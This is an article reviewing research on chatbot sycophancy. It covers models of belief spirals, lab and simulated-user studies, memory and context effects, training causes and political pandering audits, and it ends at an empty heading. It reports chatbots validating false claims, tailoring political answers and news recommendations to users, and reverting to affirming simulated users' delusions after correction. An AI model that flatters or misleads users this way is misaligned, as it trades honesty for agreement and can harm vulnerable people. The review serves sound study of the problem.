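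Participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, in each of three rounds. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1-Chat gave them another sequence. Batista and Griffiths varied how it chose the sequences:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
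| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who talked to it became more confident, although about 94 percent of them had the wrong rule. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise people's thinking but not how to choose sequences, and 11.8 percent of participants found the rule. Only about 6 percent found it with the uninstructed chatbot, so praise does not seem to have kept people from finding it.

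The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Confirming sequences led to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Random sequences led to far more discoveries than either, perhaps because an irregular set of even numbers rules out many wrong guesses at once. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16 percent never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those who saw confirming sequences.

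It is also unclear whether the uninstructed chatbot was sycophantic. After someone proposes "goes up by two", 8-10-12 is a natural next example even for a program with no tendency to please. Batista and Griffiths list this tendency towards coherence as a possible cause, along with training on human ratings. They also note that the puzzle is abstract and low-stakes. Most people don't care whether a rule about even numbers is true, so they may give up such a guess more easily than a political belief, or accept support for it less critically.

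### Users who expect flattery

To explain the convergence in their experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model in which sycophancy does no harm on average.

In their model, the chatbot has useful but imperfect information about the best answer. It tells each user its estimate, shifted by some amount in the direction that the user already leans. Users know from experience roughly how large this shift tends to be, so they subtract it. They then settle on a weighted average of their original view and the corrected advice. If b is the slant that the chatbot adds, e the slant that users expect, D the original gap between two users and w the weight they give to advice, then

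change in the gap = w × [2(b − e) − D]

For example, Ruth and Derek rated the bypass 3 and 7 out of 10. Suppose the chatbot's own estimate is 5, and both give equal weight to its advice and their original view, so w is 0.5.

| Slant added | Slant expected | Advice to Ruth and Derek | Their ratings afterwards | Gap (at first 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 and 8 | 4 and 6 | 2 |
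| 1 | 0 | 4 and 6 | 3.5 and 6.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 and 8 | 2.5 and 7.5 | 5 |

When Ruth and Derek know what slant to expect, its size makes no difference. Even when they expect none, their opinions still converge if the slant is small, but less than they would without it. The gap between their opinions grows only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap, which here means that each of them gets advice more extreme than their own opinion.

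Sycophancy can still do some harm in this model, because users know only the average slant. The more the slant varies, the less weight a sensible user gives to any advice. Users therefore make less use of the chatbot's good information, even if they correct for the flattery perfectly on average.

Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit this account. Participants who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less often, as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery. But frequent users may differ in many other ways, and the study did not measure how much slant participants expected.

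### Why the models disagree

Expecting flattery helps Ruth and Derek much more than it helps Irene, because the two models differ in what a flattering message contains. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, every message contains the chatbot's honest estimate plus a shift, so someone who knows the shift can recover the estimate. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, the flattering report replaces an honest one. If Irene is warned, she can ignore the flattering report, but she can't work out what the honest one would have been. Real replies can be of either kind. A reply with six arguments for a view and three against it still gives the user the three opposing arguments, but a reply that cites an invented study may contain nothing useful.

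The models also differ in how long the flattery lasts. Ruth and Derek each get one message, whose slant depends only on which way they lean. Irene gets a hundred, and each depends on what the earlier ones have led her to say. A model with a single message can't produce a spiral, so it may describe a few minutes of advice well but not a conversation that lasts for weeks.

The two models disagree less than they seem to, because one predicts an average and the other a risk. Most users' beliefs could move closer together while a few users spiral into delusion. This can happen even among naive users if flattery is infrequent. With π at 0.2 and a long enough conversation, someone who starts out 69 percent sure that the supplement works still has about a four in five chance of becoming convinced of the truth. Someone who starts out doubting the supplement has an even higher chance, so the two will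 usually end up agreeing.

Conlon and Schwardmann's model also assumes that one answer is best for both users. That is reasonable for a question about how to calculate a tax bill, but less reasonable for the bypass, because a shopkeeper and a commuter might disagree about it even if they knew the same facts.

These models all assume that the chatbot is sycophantic. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, ask when a company would choose to make it so even if agreement earned no reward. The company in their model wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones it advertises. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating how far the chatbot's answers differ from what the user already thinks, because a well-informed source would differ sharply. But if users check surprising answers much more often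 than expected ones, the company gains by moving some answers towards the user's opinion, where users are less likely to check them. Warning people to be careful could therefore backfire if they respond by checking only the answers they dislike.

### When chatbots learn from their users

A chatbot's opinions can change too, since companies train new versions partly on what people write and which replies they prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this creates a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again from those people. The paper predicts that a population caught in this loop will settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change. This homogenisation would put everyone in a single echo chamber, whereas a chatbot that tailored its flattery to each user would create a separate one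 for each.

In one mathematical model, many users and one chatbot try to estimate the same number. Each user regularly makes a private, imperfect measurement and consults the chatbot. The chatbot has no measurements of its own and only combines what the users believe, but the users mistake its view for independent evidence. When the chatbot repeats a user's opinion back to her, she counts her own evidence twice. She then reports her increased confidence to the chatbot, which passes it on to the other users.

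The outcome depends on how much the users and the chatbot trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each user's belief, λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the chatbot's, and n the number of users. Each trip around the loop multiplies the echoed confidence by n × λ₁ × λ₂. If this product is 1 or less, the users eventually find the right number. If it is more than 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 users, this happens even if both weights are just above 0.1.

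This result is less alarming than it sounds. "False" here means that the final estimate isn't exactly right, so a group that stopped learning after many good measurements might still be very close. A billion users wouldn't guarantee lock-in either, because people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues note. They also acknowledge that fact-checking would work against the loop, as would abilities that chatbots acquire without copying people.

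The researchers then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with differing opinions on a topic from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. Another copy of the model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics tested, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions clustered near one end of the scale.

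But the simulation almost guaranteed some convergence, because the simulated people were told to treat the authority as an expert and received no new evidence to contradict it. The move to an extreme is more surprising, since averaging opinions should lead to the middle. It may reflect the model's biases or the way it summarises, in which case real people might not move the same way.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. If people's ideas were narrowing, variety should fall over time, and faster after each switch to a version trained on newer data.

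Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could examine, although some other measures didn't show this for the last one. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures showed less variety after an update, but only two of these declines were statistically significant.

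These results are weak evidence of a change in beliefs. People may write about fewer subjects because they have found out what a chatbot is good for, without changing their minds. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest a randomised experiment, for instance with a browser extension that alters chatbot replies for some users but not others.

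## Tests of whether history and memory make models agree more

Chandra and colleagues had to assume how often Irene's chatbot would flatter her. Other researchers have measured how often real models agree with people, and whether earlier conversations or a memory profile raise the rate. They usually give a model some context, send it an opinion or a question, and score the reply.

### Agreement with a single opinion

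Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) ran an early test without conversation history in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*. They took 333 opinions from tweets about atheism, climate change, feminism and abortion, tidied up the wording, and sent each one to five models without further instructions. Two of the models, Blenderbot and Godel, were small and old even then. The others were a Llama model, Davinci and GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT at the time. On average, the models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with individual ratios between 1.63 and 6.22. Godel, for example, agreed that feminists are unstable, while ChatGPT objected to a sweeping claim about religious people.

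This is weak evidence for the paper's title. A model that gives everyone the same opinions can agree with many people without flattering them. Of the 333 opinions, 199 favoured the cause and 134 opposed it, so a model that always supported all four causes would agree about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed, which is close to the lowest ratio in the study. The average ratio is harder to explain this way, unless the models also tended to give evasive replies to opinions they didn't share. But the test counted a model as agreeing when it accepted that climate change is a serious threat, which is hardly sycophantic.

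### Two weeks of real conversation

To measure what history adds, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without real conversation histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini the questions they would normally ask a chatbot. They sent an average of 90 messages each in one continuous conversation, on subjects such as coursework, budgeting and cooking.

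The researchers then gave five models ten stories about everyday conflicts, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" The stories came from a Reddit forum where readers judge the poster's behaviour, and the readers had decided against the poster in all ten cases. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered under four conditions: with no context, after a student's own chats, with a memory profile that a model had generated from those chats, and after unrelated chats of the same length about facts and writing tasks.

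| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change after unrelated chats | Change after the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no clear change | no clear change | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 points | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 points | no clear change | no clear change |
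| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 points | +25 points | no clear change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from siding with the user in 30 percent of cases to roughly three-quarters. Oddly, the short profile had much more effect than the full conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues suggest this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the conversations did not. Some of the apparent effect of memory may therefore come from the instruction. How well Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini understood the student's personality also made no significant difference, which suggests that these models were not tailoring their flattery to the person.

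The study could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, because companies don't offer them through the interface researchers use. Those features may select details more carefully or come with different instructions. The figures for Llama 4 Scout are also less reliable than the others. Long contexts sometimes made it produce gibberish, so the researchers discarded 38 percent of the students' histories and 55 percent of the unrelated ones.

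The changes in the table are more trustworthy than the starting rates. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the Reddit stories so that any student could plausibly have sent them, which may have removed some of the damning details. In one story from the study's survey, a user keeps finding hair in a friend's cooking and suggests that she wear a hairnet. A sensible adviser could say that the user did nothing wrong. But the models saw the same stories with and without context, so a harsh standard for judging users can't easily explain why the models' answers changed.

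Jain and colleagues also tested for perspective sycophancy. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one possible US government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student then rated, from 1 to 4, how closely the answers matched their own politics. On average, answers that drew on a student's history matched the student's politics no better than answers without it.

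The models agreed with students more when the conversation history revealed the student's politics. The researchers had each model describe the student's political views, and the students rated the descriptions for accuracy. When a student called the description very accurate, Claude's policy answers agreed with the student's views about 0.4 points more than when it could infer nothing, for example because the student had talked only about statistics and laboratory results. For GPT 4.1 Mini the difference was about 0.25 points.

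In 48 percent of the pairs, students rated the answer generated with history differently from the one generated without it. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that context often changes how people see an answer, but some of the differences must be due to chance, because a model's answers can vary even when the context is identical. For example, a model that has to name one policy on election integrity may propose photo identification the first time and paper ballots the next.

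### When agreement is a mistake

Reddit verdicts are a rough standard for when a model should disagree. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) instead label each claim before giving it to any model. Their labels include well supported, refuted, contested and impossible to verify. They then count only inappropriate agreement, in which a model validates or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

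This can catch some subtle forms of sycophancy. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The bad reply describes various theories and calls the science complex and still debated. It never says that vaccines cause autism, but it doesn't correct the false premise either. A good reply would say that the evidence is strongly against a link. To score replies at scale, the researchers used a language model that was given the labels. Its judgements matched those of human experts about 92 percent of the time.

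Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to invite agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately about 22 percent of the time on average, although individual models ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent. The researchers then repeated the messages with different kinds of context in front of them:

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
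|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different person | no clear change |
| Long run of maths, science and coding questions | −1.45 points |
| Long conversation with the user | +1.70 points |
| Long conversation with a different person | +2.2 points |
| User's profile, then the long run of maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 points |
| User's profile, then a long conversation with the user | +3.53 points |

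Personal conversation made the models more agreeable, even when it came from someone else. A long stretch of neutral text made them slightly less agreeable, so length alone does not explain the increase. The models may continue the sociable tone of a personal conversation, whereas exam-style questions set a tone in which answers are right or wrong. In Jain and colleagues' study, by contrast, unrelated chats raised agreement in three models and lowered it in one. Those chats included writing tasks as well as facts, so the content of neutral text may matter too, although the study also used mostly different models.

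In the Meta tests, the profile itself added 6.97 points in a new chat but only 1.82 after a long conversation with the same user. This also counts against the guess, based on the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, that a profile might matter more after a long conversation. The conversation may already have contained what the profile would have added, or the profile may have had less influence because it was further from the question. In these conversations, though, the chatbot hadn't agreed with the user for many rounds, so Nadia's case remains untested.

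All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often with a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newest models tested, went from 24 to 34 percent. The developers have all since released newer models, and the tests ran with extended reasoning switched off, so current chatbots may do better or worse.

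The users' manner also mattered. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14 percent from users who invited it. A person who is defensive about an opinion is therefore less likely to hear what is wrong with it, much as in an echo chamber.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think they overestimated the effect of personalisation by using invented users, because real people reveal their preferences less clearly and less often. Yet Jain and colleagues found larger effects in some models when they used profiles of real people. The instruction to personalise probably explains part of the difference. The types of question also differed, and it is easier to side with someone in an argument about cooking than to accept a claim that the evidence refutes.

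Memory software can have even larger effects when the questions target what it has stored. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) connected several models to four memory systems, which retrieve some stored details for each new question. In one test, the user made a false factual claim related to their own profile. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to sycophancy, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Qwen3-32B fell from 92 to between 52 and 60.

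Hu and colleagues traced some of the problem to retrieval. The memory systems returned stored details even when they were irrelevant to the question, and the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. A memory system could avoid some of this by retrieving nothing when no memory is relevant. The filters that Hu and colleagues tried only partly reduced the problem and often made useful personalisation worse.

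### Debating and reading

A conversation can also contain arguments against the model's first answer, or long texts from other people. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such material in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, had it do a task that added text to its context, and then asked the question again.

Geng and colleagues use a model's "belief" to mean something they can observe from outside. A stated belief is the model's answer, either a choice between two positions or a rating from 0 to 100. They also recorded behaviour, such as which of several software tools the model picked for a task, where each choice implied a position. For instance, picking a vegan restaurant would imply some support for veganism. They make no claim about what the model believes internally, and they note that people's stated beliefs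 don't always match their real ones either.

For the first set of tasks, two models from different companies debated moral dilemmas and requests that one of them would answer and the other would refuse. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position on 54.7 percent of the questions, compared with 24.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 changed its position even more often when the other model used a set persuasion technique instead of debating freely. The rate was highest, at 72.7 percent, when the technique was to present relevant information. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while changes in behaviour kept growing as the conversation went on.

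Geng and colleagues counted changed answers without judging whether the arguments justified the changes, and it is reasonable to change an answer after hearing good arguments. GPT-5 may not have become more permissive, since Claude often refused the risky requests and its objections could persuade GPT-5 that a request was harmful. The count also includes any answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question twice. Even so, a persistent user could easily sway a model that changes sides on half of such questions.

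In the second set of tasks, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers, without anyone trying to persuade them, and then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2 percent of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5 percent, and the overall shift was towards the politics of the text. When the models did their own web research on the same subjects, Grok 4 changed its position on 10.8 percent and GPT-5 on 1.7 percent. Geng and colleagues point out that research software tends to save short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books, so the models took in less of any one viewpoint. But Grok 4's choices of action, unlike its answers, changed about as often after research (24.7 percent) as after reading (23.3 percent).

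The texts could influence answers about topics they did not discuss directly. For a few conservative texts that Grok 4 had responded to strongly, the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question, and the model still changed its answer 90 percent of the time. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed its answer 90 percent of the time when it read only those 200 sentences, so for these texts, either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text seems to have been enough to change its answers.

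These results suggest that agreeing with the user is one case of a broader tendency to follow the context. If Nadia uploaded a long book against rent control and asked for a summary, the chatbot might argue against her more than before. History makes a model more agreeable when most of it expresses the user's own views, as in a diary-like conversation or a memory profile.

### Does human feedback teach models to flatter?

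Context can only bring out a tendency to agree that the model already has from training. The usual explanation for that tendency is training on human ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence for this explanation. It reported sycophancy in five assistants and found that people tended to prefer replies that matched their own beliefs. Some forms of sycophancy increased when the researchers optimised Claude 2 more strongly to score well on a model of human preferences.

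Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked how strong this preference is in three large collections of human choices between replies. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released, hired workers imagined they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on replies to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values, the raters came from five countries.

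| Collection | Preferred reply was more validating | Equally validating | Less validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People most often rated the two replies equally, but when they preferred one, it was somewhat more often the more validating one. This preference was also frequently strong when the user's claim was correct, and in those cases the validating reply may simply have been more accurate. It is therefore too simple to say that raters like to hear that they are right.

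When users made an unfounded moral judgement or gave an unfair account of a dispute, the preference for validation in Chatbot Arena rose above its overall average, to 23.4 percentage points. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is also the dataset in which raters judged replies to their own messages. People may welcome flattery about their own quarrels but dislike it in replies to someone else. If so, a company could reduce the problem by choosing different raters.

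A weak preference could still produce a noticeably sycophantic model, because training repeatedly pushes a model towards high scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the ratings but did not train a model on them, so they haven't shown that the ratings are harmless. Their result weakens the claim that human feedback fully explains sycophancy, but Sharma and colleagues' test with Claude 2 still suggests that it is part of the explanation.

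Another possible cause is the AI judges that companies increasingly use alongside human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well under 20 such guides, and other copies to score well under guides that favoured the opposite values.

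After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent under the guides that emphasised the values and 36.9 percent under their opposites. The difference was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they chose 20 at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows how training a model on an innocent-sounding goal can teach it flattery, but not how often this happens at large companies.

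### Telling a model not to agree

Instructions might make a model less agreeable. In a Georgia Tech simulation from October 2026, an instruction not to simply agree with the user reduced the number of delusion-affirming answers by 73.8 percent. This is a relative reduction, equivalent to a drop from 40 such answers in 100 to about 10, or from 4 to about 1.

Such an instruction may stop working if it is given mid-conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, ran conversations between simulated deluded users and several models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5. Luthra tried telling the model to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess its own behaviour. Each time, the model pushed back on the delusion, then returned to affirming it within a few turns once the user brought it up again.

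The models correctly criticised the same claims when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so they had the knowledge to object. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreeable replies outweigh a brief correction, which would fit the account of context as accumulating evidence. The experiments were small and did not test this explanation. If it is right, starting a new chat would help more than asking for honesty halfway through an old one.

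Other simulations of this kind have found large differences between models. *The Psychogenic Machine* introduced a test that uses 12-step conversations. In its 2025 results, all the models tested tended to perpetuate delusions, which the paper described as an "echo chamber of one". In a later test by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more cautious, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

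Tests with simulated users can show what a model will write, but not how its replies would affect a person. The simulated user in Luthra's tests returned to the delusion after each correction, whereas a real person might have had second thoughts, lost interest or called a friend. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that the earlier simulations it reviews did not draw on real users' chats, so the simulated users' messages may also be unrealistic.

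An encouraging reply also doesn't prove that the chatbot made anyone's delusion worse. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that some people's delusions might have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote, and that the obvious alternative, contradicting the delusion, often doesn't work. The same uncertainty applies to milder beliefs. Jain and colleagues showed that a memory profile makes some models more likely to tell students they were in the right in a quarrel, but did not measure whether hearing this would change a student's opinion of it.

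## Tests with simulated left-wing and right-wing users

Two analyses of political conversations with chatbots from March 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both used language models to play users with different politics. One found that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards whatever the user believed. The other, in the Financial Times, found that chatbots nudged people away from the extremes. Much of the conflict arises because the analyses counted different things.

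### Arguing with ChatGPT and Grok

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 play five American characters: a populist right-wing activist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. Each character had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. In early 2026, the researchers ran each version 100 times with ChatGPT-4o, by then an older model, and repeated the test with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

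The characters talked about immigration, elections and vaccines. They never named their ideology, but they argued for its positions and had instructions to persuade the chatbot. A character ended the conversation with one codeword if it thought it had succeeded and another if it gave up.

The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, according to *AI Pandering*. In GPT-4o's assessment of the transcripts, the users usually held their positions and almost never abandoned them.

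But a chatbot could agree with both sides without contradicting itself. The populist character believed that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, and the liberal one believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. The codewords also depend on when a character thinks it has succeeded. *AI Pandering* describes the effect as strongest with extreme and confrontational users, but confrontational users declared success in only 50 to 89 percent of conversations, depending on their politics, compared with 68 to 98 percent for sympathetic ones. This may just be because confrontational characters are harder to satisfy.

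The news recommendations are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on the simulated user's judgement. Grok made 95 percent of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the two conservative characters, and 81 percent of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal ones. The tailoring extended to books and restaurants. Two-thirds of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell went to the populist right-winger, and 39 percent of its health-food restaurant recommendations went to the progressive, who would have received 20 percent if politics made no difference.

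Answers about facts varied less. After the conversations, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a plain "no" to the populist right-winger about 60 to 70 percent of the time, and to the centrist and liberal characters more than 85 percent of the time. Its hedged answers typically mentioned concerns or allegations before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT told almost everyone that vaccines do not do more harm than good, and it attributed global warming to human activity regardless of who was asking.

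The researchers also asked for confidence ratings from 0 to 100. Grok's average confidence rating that the 2020 elections were secure varied with the user's politics, but stayed between roughly 80 and 100. The phrase "diverging political realities" in the paper's subtitle fits the news recommendations better than these answers.

The chatbots may have been responding to the characters' words without classifying their politics. When Bisbee and colleagues showed GPT-4o the opening messages and asked it to name the speaker's ideology, it often confused the two conservative characters with each other. Yet ChatGPT expressed measurably different levels of confidence in the 2020 elections to those two characters.

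### Speed, persistence and real conversations

Most of the adjustment appeared at the start of the conversation. Bisbee and colleagues scored how similar in meaning each reply was to the user's message, with 1 meaning identical. Average scores were mostly between 0.65 and 0.80, and each further step in a conversation added only 0.0016. The populist right-winger accounted for most of the increase, because the first replies to that character were the least similar. A high score doesn't necessarily mean agreement, since a rebuttal can use similar language to the claim it rebuts.

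The characters discussed the three topics in random order, which let the researchers check whether the effect carried over from one topic to the next. It did, but only slightly, with similarity rising by 0.0055 with each new topic. The earlier topics appear to have remained in the context, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot would treat the user the same way in a new chat.

Bisbee and colleagues expect their results to overstate what happens in ordinary use, because their characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. So they also looked at 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, the collection of real chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Qiu and colleagues had used.

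They listed 60 pairs of terms that American conservatives and liberals use for the same thing, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They then scored the language of each user and of ChatGPT from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms), excluding conversations where the user asked for a partisan text. When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. Adjusting for topic, country and model version barely changed this result. Among conversations by the same person, the difference was 0.42 points.

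This shows that ChatGPT picked up real users' vocabulary, but not that it agreed with them. "Voter fraud" counts as a conservative term even in a reply explaining that voter fraud is rare. The comparison within users is also weak evidence about lasting political identity, because many people's scores switched between left and right from one conversation to the next.

### The Financial Times analysis

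John Burn-Murdoch's column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (28 March 2026) drew on data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the main results. On average, Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. Grok nudged most people rightward and the others nudged most people leftward, but even Grok pulled committed conservatives towards the centre, and even the other three pulled people on the far left towards it. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

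James Rosen-Birch described and criticised the method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, told half of them what to believe based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with each chatbot. He then estimated each user's final view as a weighted average:

final view = 0.8 × user's initial view + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Conlon and Schwardmann's model makes the same assumption about users who expect no flattery. In this model too, two such users' views always converge if the chatbot's answers to them differ less than their views do.

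Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 percent weight has no good basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in Science, but that study measured how far people moved when models were instructed to persuade them, not how far people generally move towards a chatbot's opinion. Rosen-Birch also doubts that a conversation between two language models can stand in for one with a person, and complains that the column ignores sycophancy.

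Changing the weight would change the size of the estimated effect but not its direction, as long as people move at least a little towards the answer they get. The calculation also partly accounts for sycophancy. If a chatbot shifts its answers towards its users, left-wing and right-wing users get answers that are further apart, and the estimated convergence is smaller.

The assumption that people move towards the chatbot's position is a bigger weakness. Someone who gets a moderate answer with three new arguments for their own side might become more extreme, just as Ruth might soften after hearing one new argument for the bypass.

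From Arse to Elbow raises the separate problem of where the centre lies. In Burn-Murdoch's charts, most Americans seemed to be on the left, with many at the far-left end. The blogger discussed this with him on the social network Bluesky and reports learning that the survey questions had been chosen to bring out differences between Democrats and Republicans. By the blogger's account, the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, a nudge away from the far left could just be a nudge away from the Democratic mainstream. The middle of such a scale depends on the questions asked, and it may not be the expert view or the best-supported one.

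### How one reply can flatter and moderate

Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot that landlords are bleeding people dry and that the city should freeze every rent. On a scale from 0 (no limits on rent) to 10 (freeze every rent), her position is 10. The chatbot replies that she is right to be angry, that nobody should lose their home to a sudden rent increase, and that the city should cap yearly increases but exempt new buildings so that developers keep building. This reply validates her feelings and accepts her account of the problem, but it supports a policy at perhaps 7 on the scale.

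Omar, who lets out three flats, tells the same chatbot that rent control is theft. His position is 1. The chatbot expresses sympathy about his rising costs and suggests a cap that would apply only to extreme rent increases, which is about a 4.

An audit like that of Bisbee and colleagues could count both conversations as pandering, because the chatbot took each user's side in tone and gave them different answers to the same question. But under Burn-Murdoch's formula, Nadia moves to 9.4 and Omar to 1.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 9 to 7.8. If the chatbot had told both of them 5.5, the gap would have shrunk to 7.2. In this example, flattery reduces the convergence by a third but does not reverse it.

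### Audits that score the model's position

A later audit shows that some models do behave like Nadia's chatbot. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. The simulated user revealed a political view over seven messages, asked a direct question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a straight answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted replies that only described both sides as refusals to take a position and left them out of the averages.

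| Model | Refused to take a position on abortion | Average positions, from the lowest-scoring user group to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate when it answered |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none |

GPT-5.5 moved towards every group of users, but its answers were more moderate for strongly conservative users, averaging close to the midpoint, than for strongly liberal users, who got answers much nearer their own end of the scale. DeepSeek and Grok took a position with strongly conservative users only a minority of the time, but when they did, their answers were at the very end of the scale.

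A refusal that lists both sides is different from a reply that recommends a compromise, and it may affect the reader differently. Scoring the refusals at 5 would hide this difference and make most of these models look centrist. Whether a model refuses can also depend on the user. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else.

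The models reacted to what the user said even before the direct question. By the fourth statement of opinion, Claude's replies to strongly conservative users averaged 2.97, well on the anti-abortion side, but every reply argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. An auditor would find more accommodation in these replies than in Claude's answers to the direct question, most of which were refusals.

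The topic also mattered. All six models adapted to the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so all of them were able to adapt. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six did not adapt to the user. This fits Bisbee and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT's answers about vaccines hardly changed, and it means that an audit with more settled questions will find less pandering.

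### What the simulated user reveals

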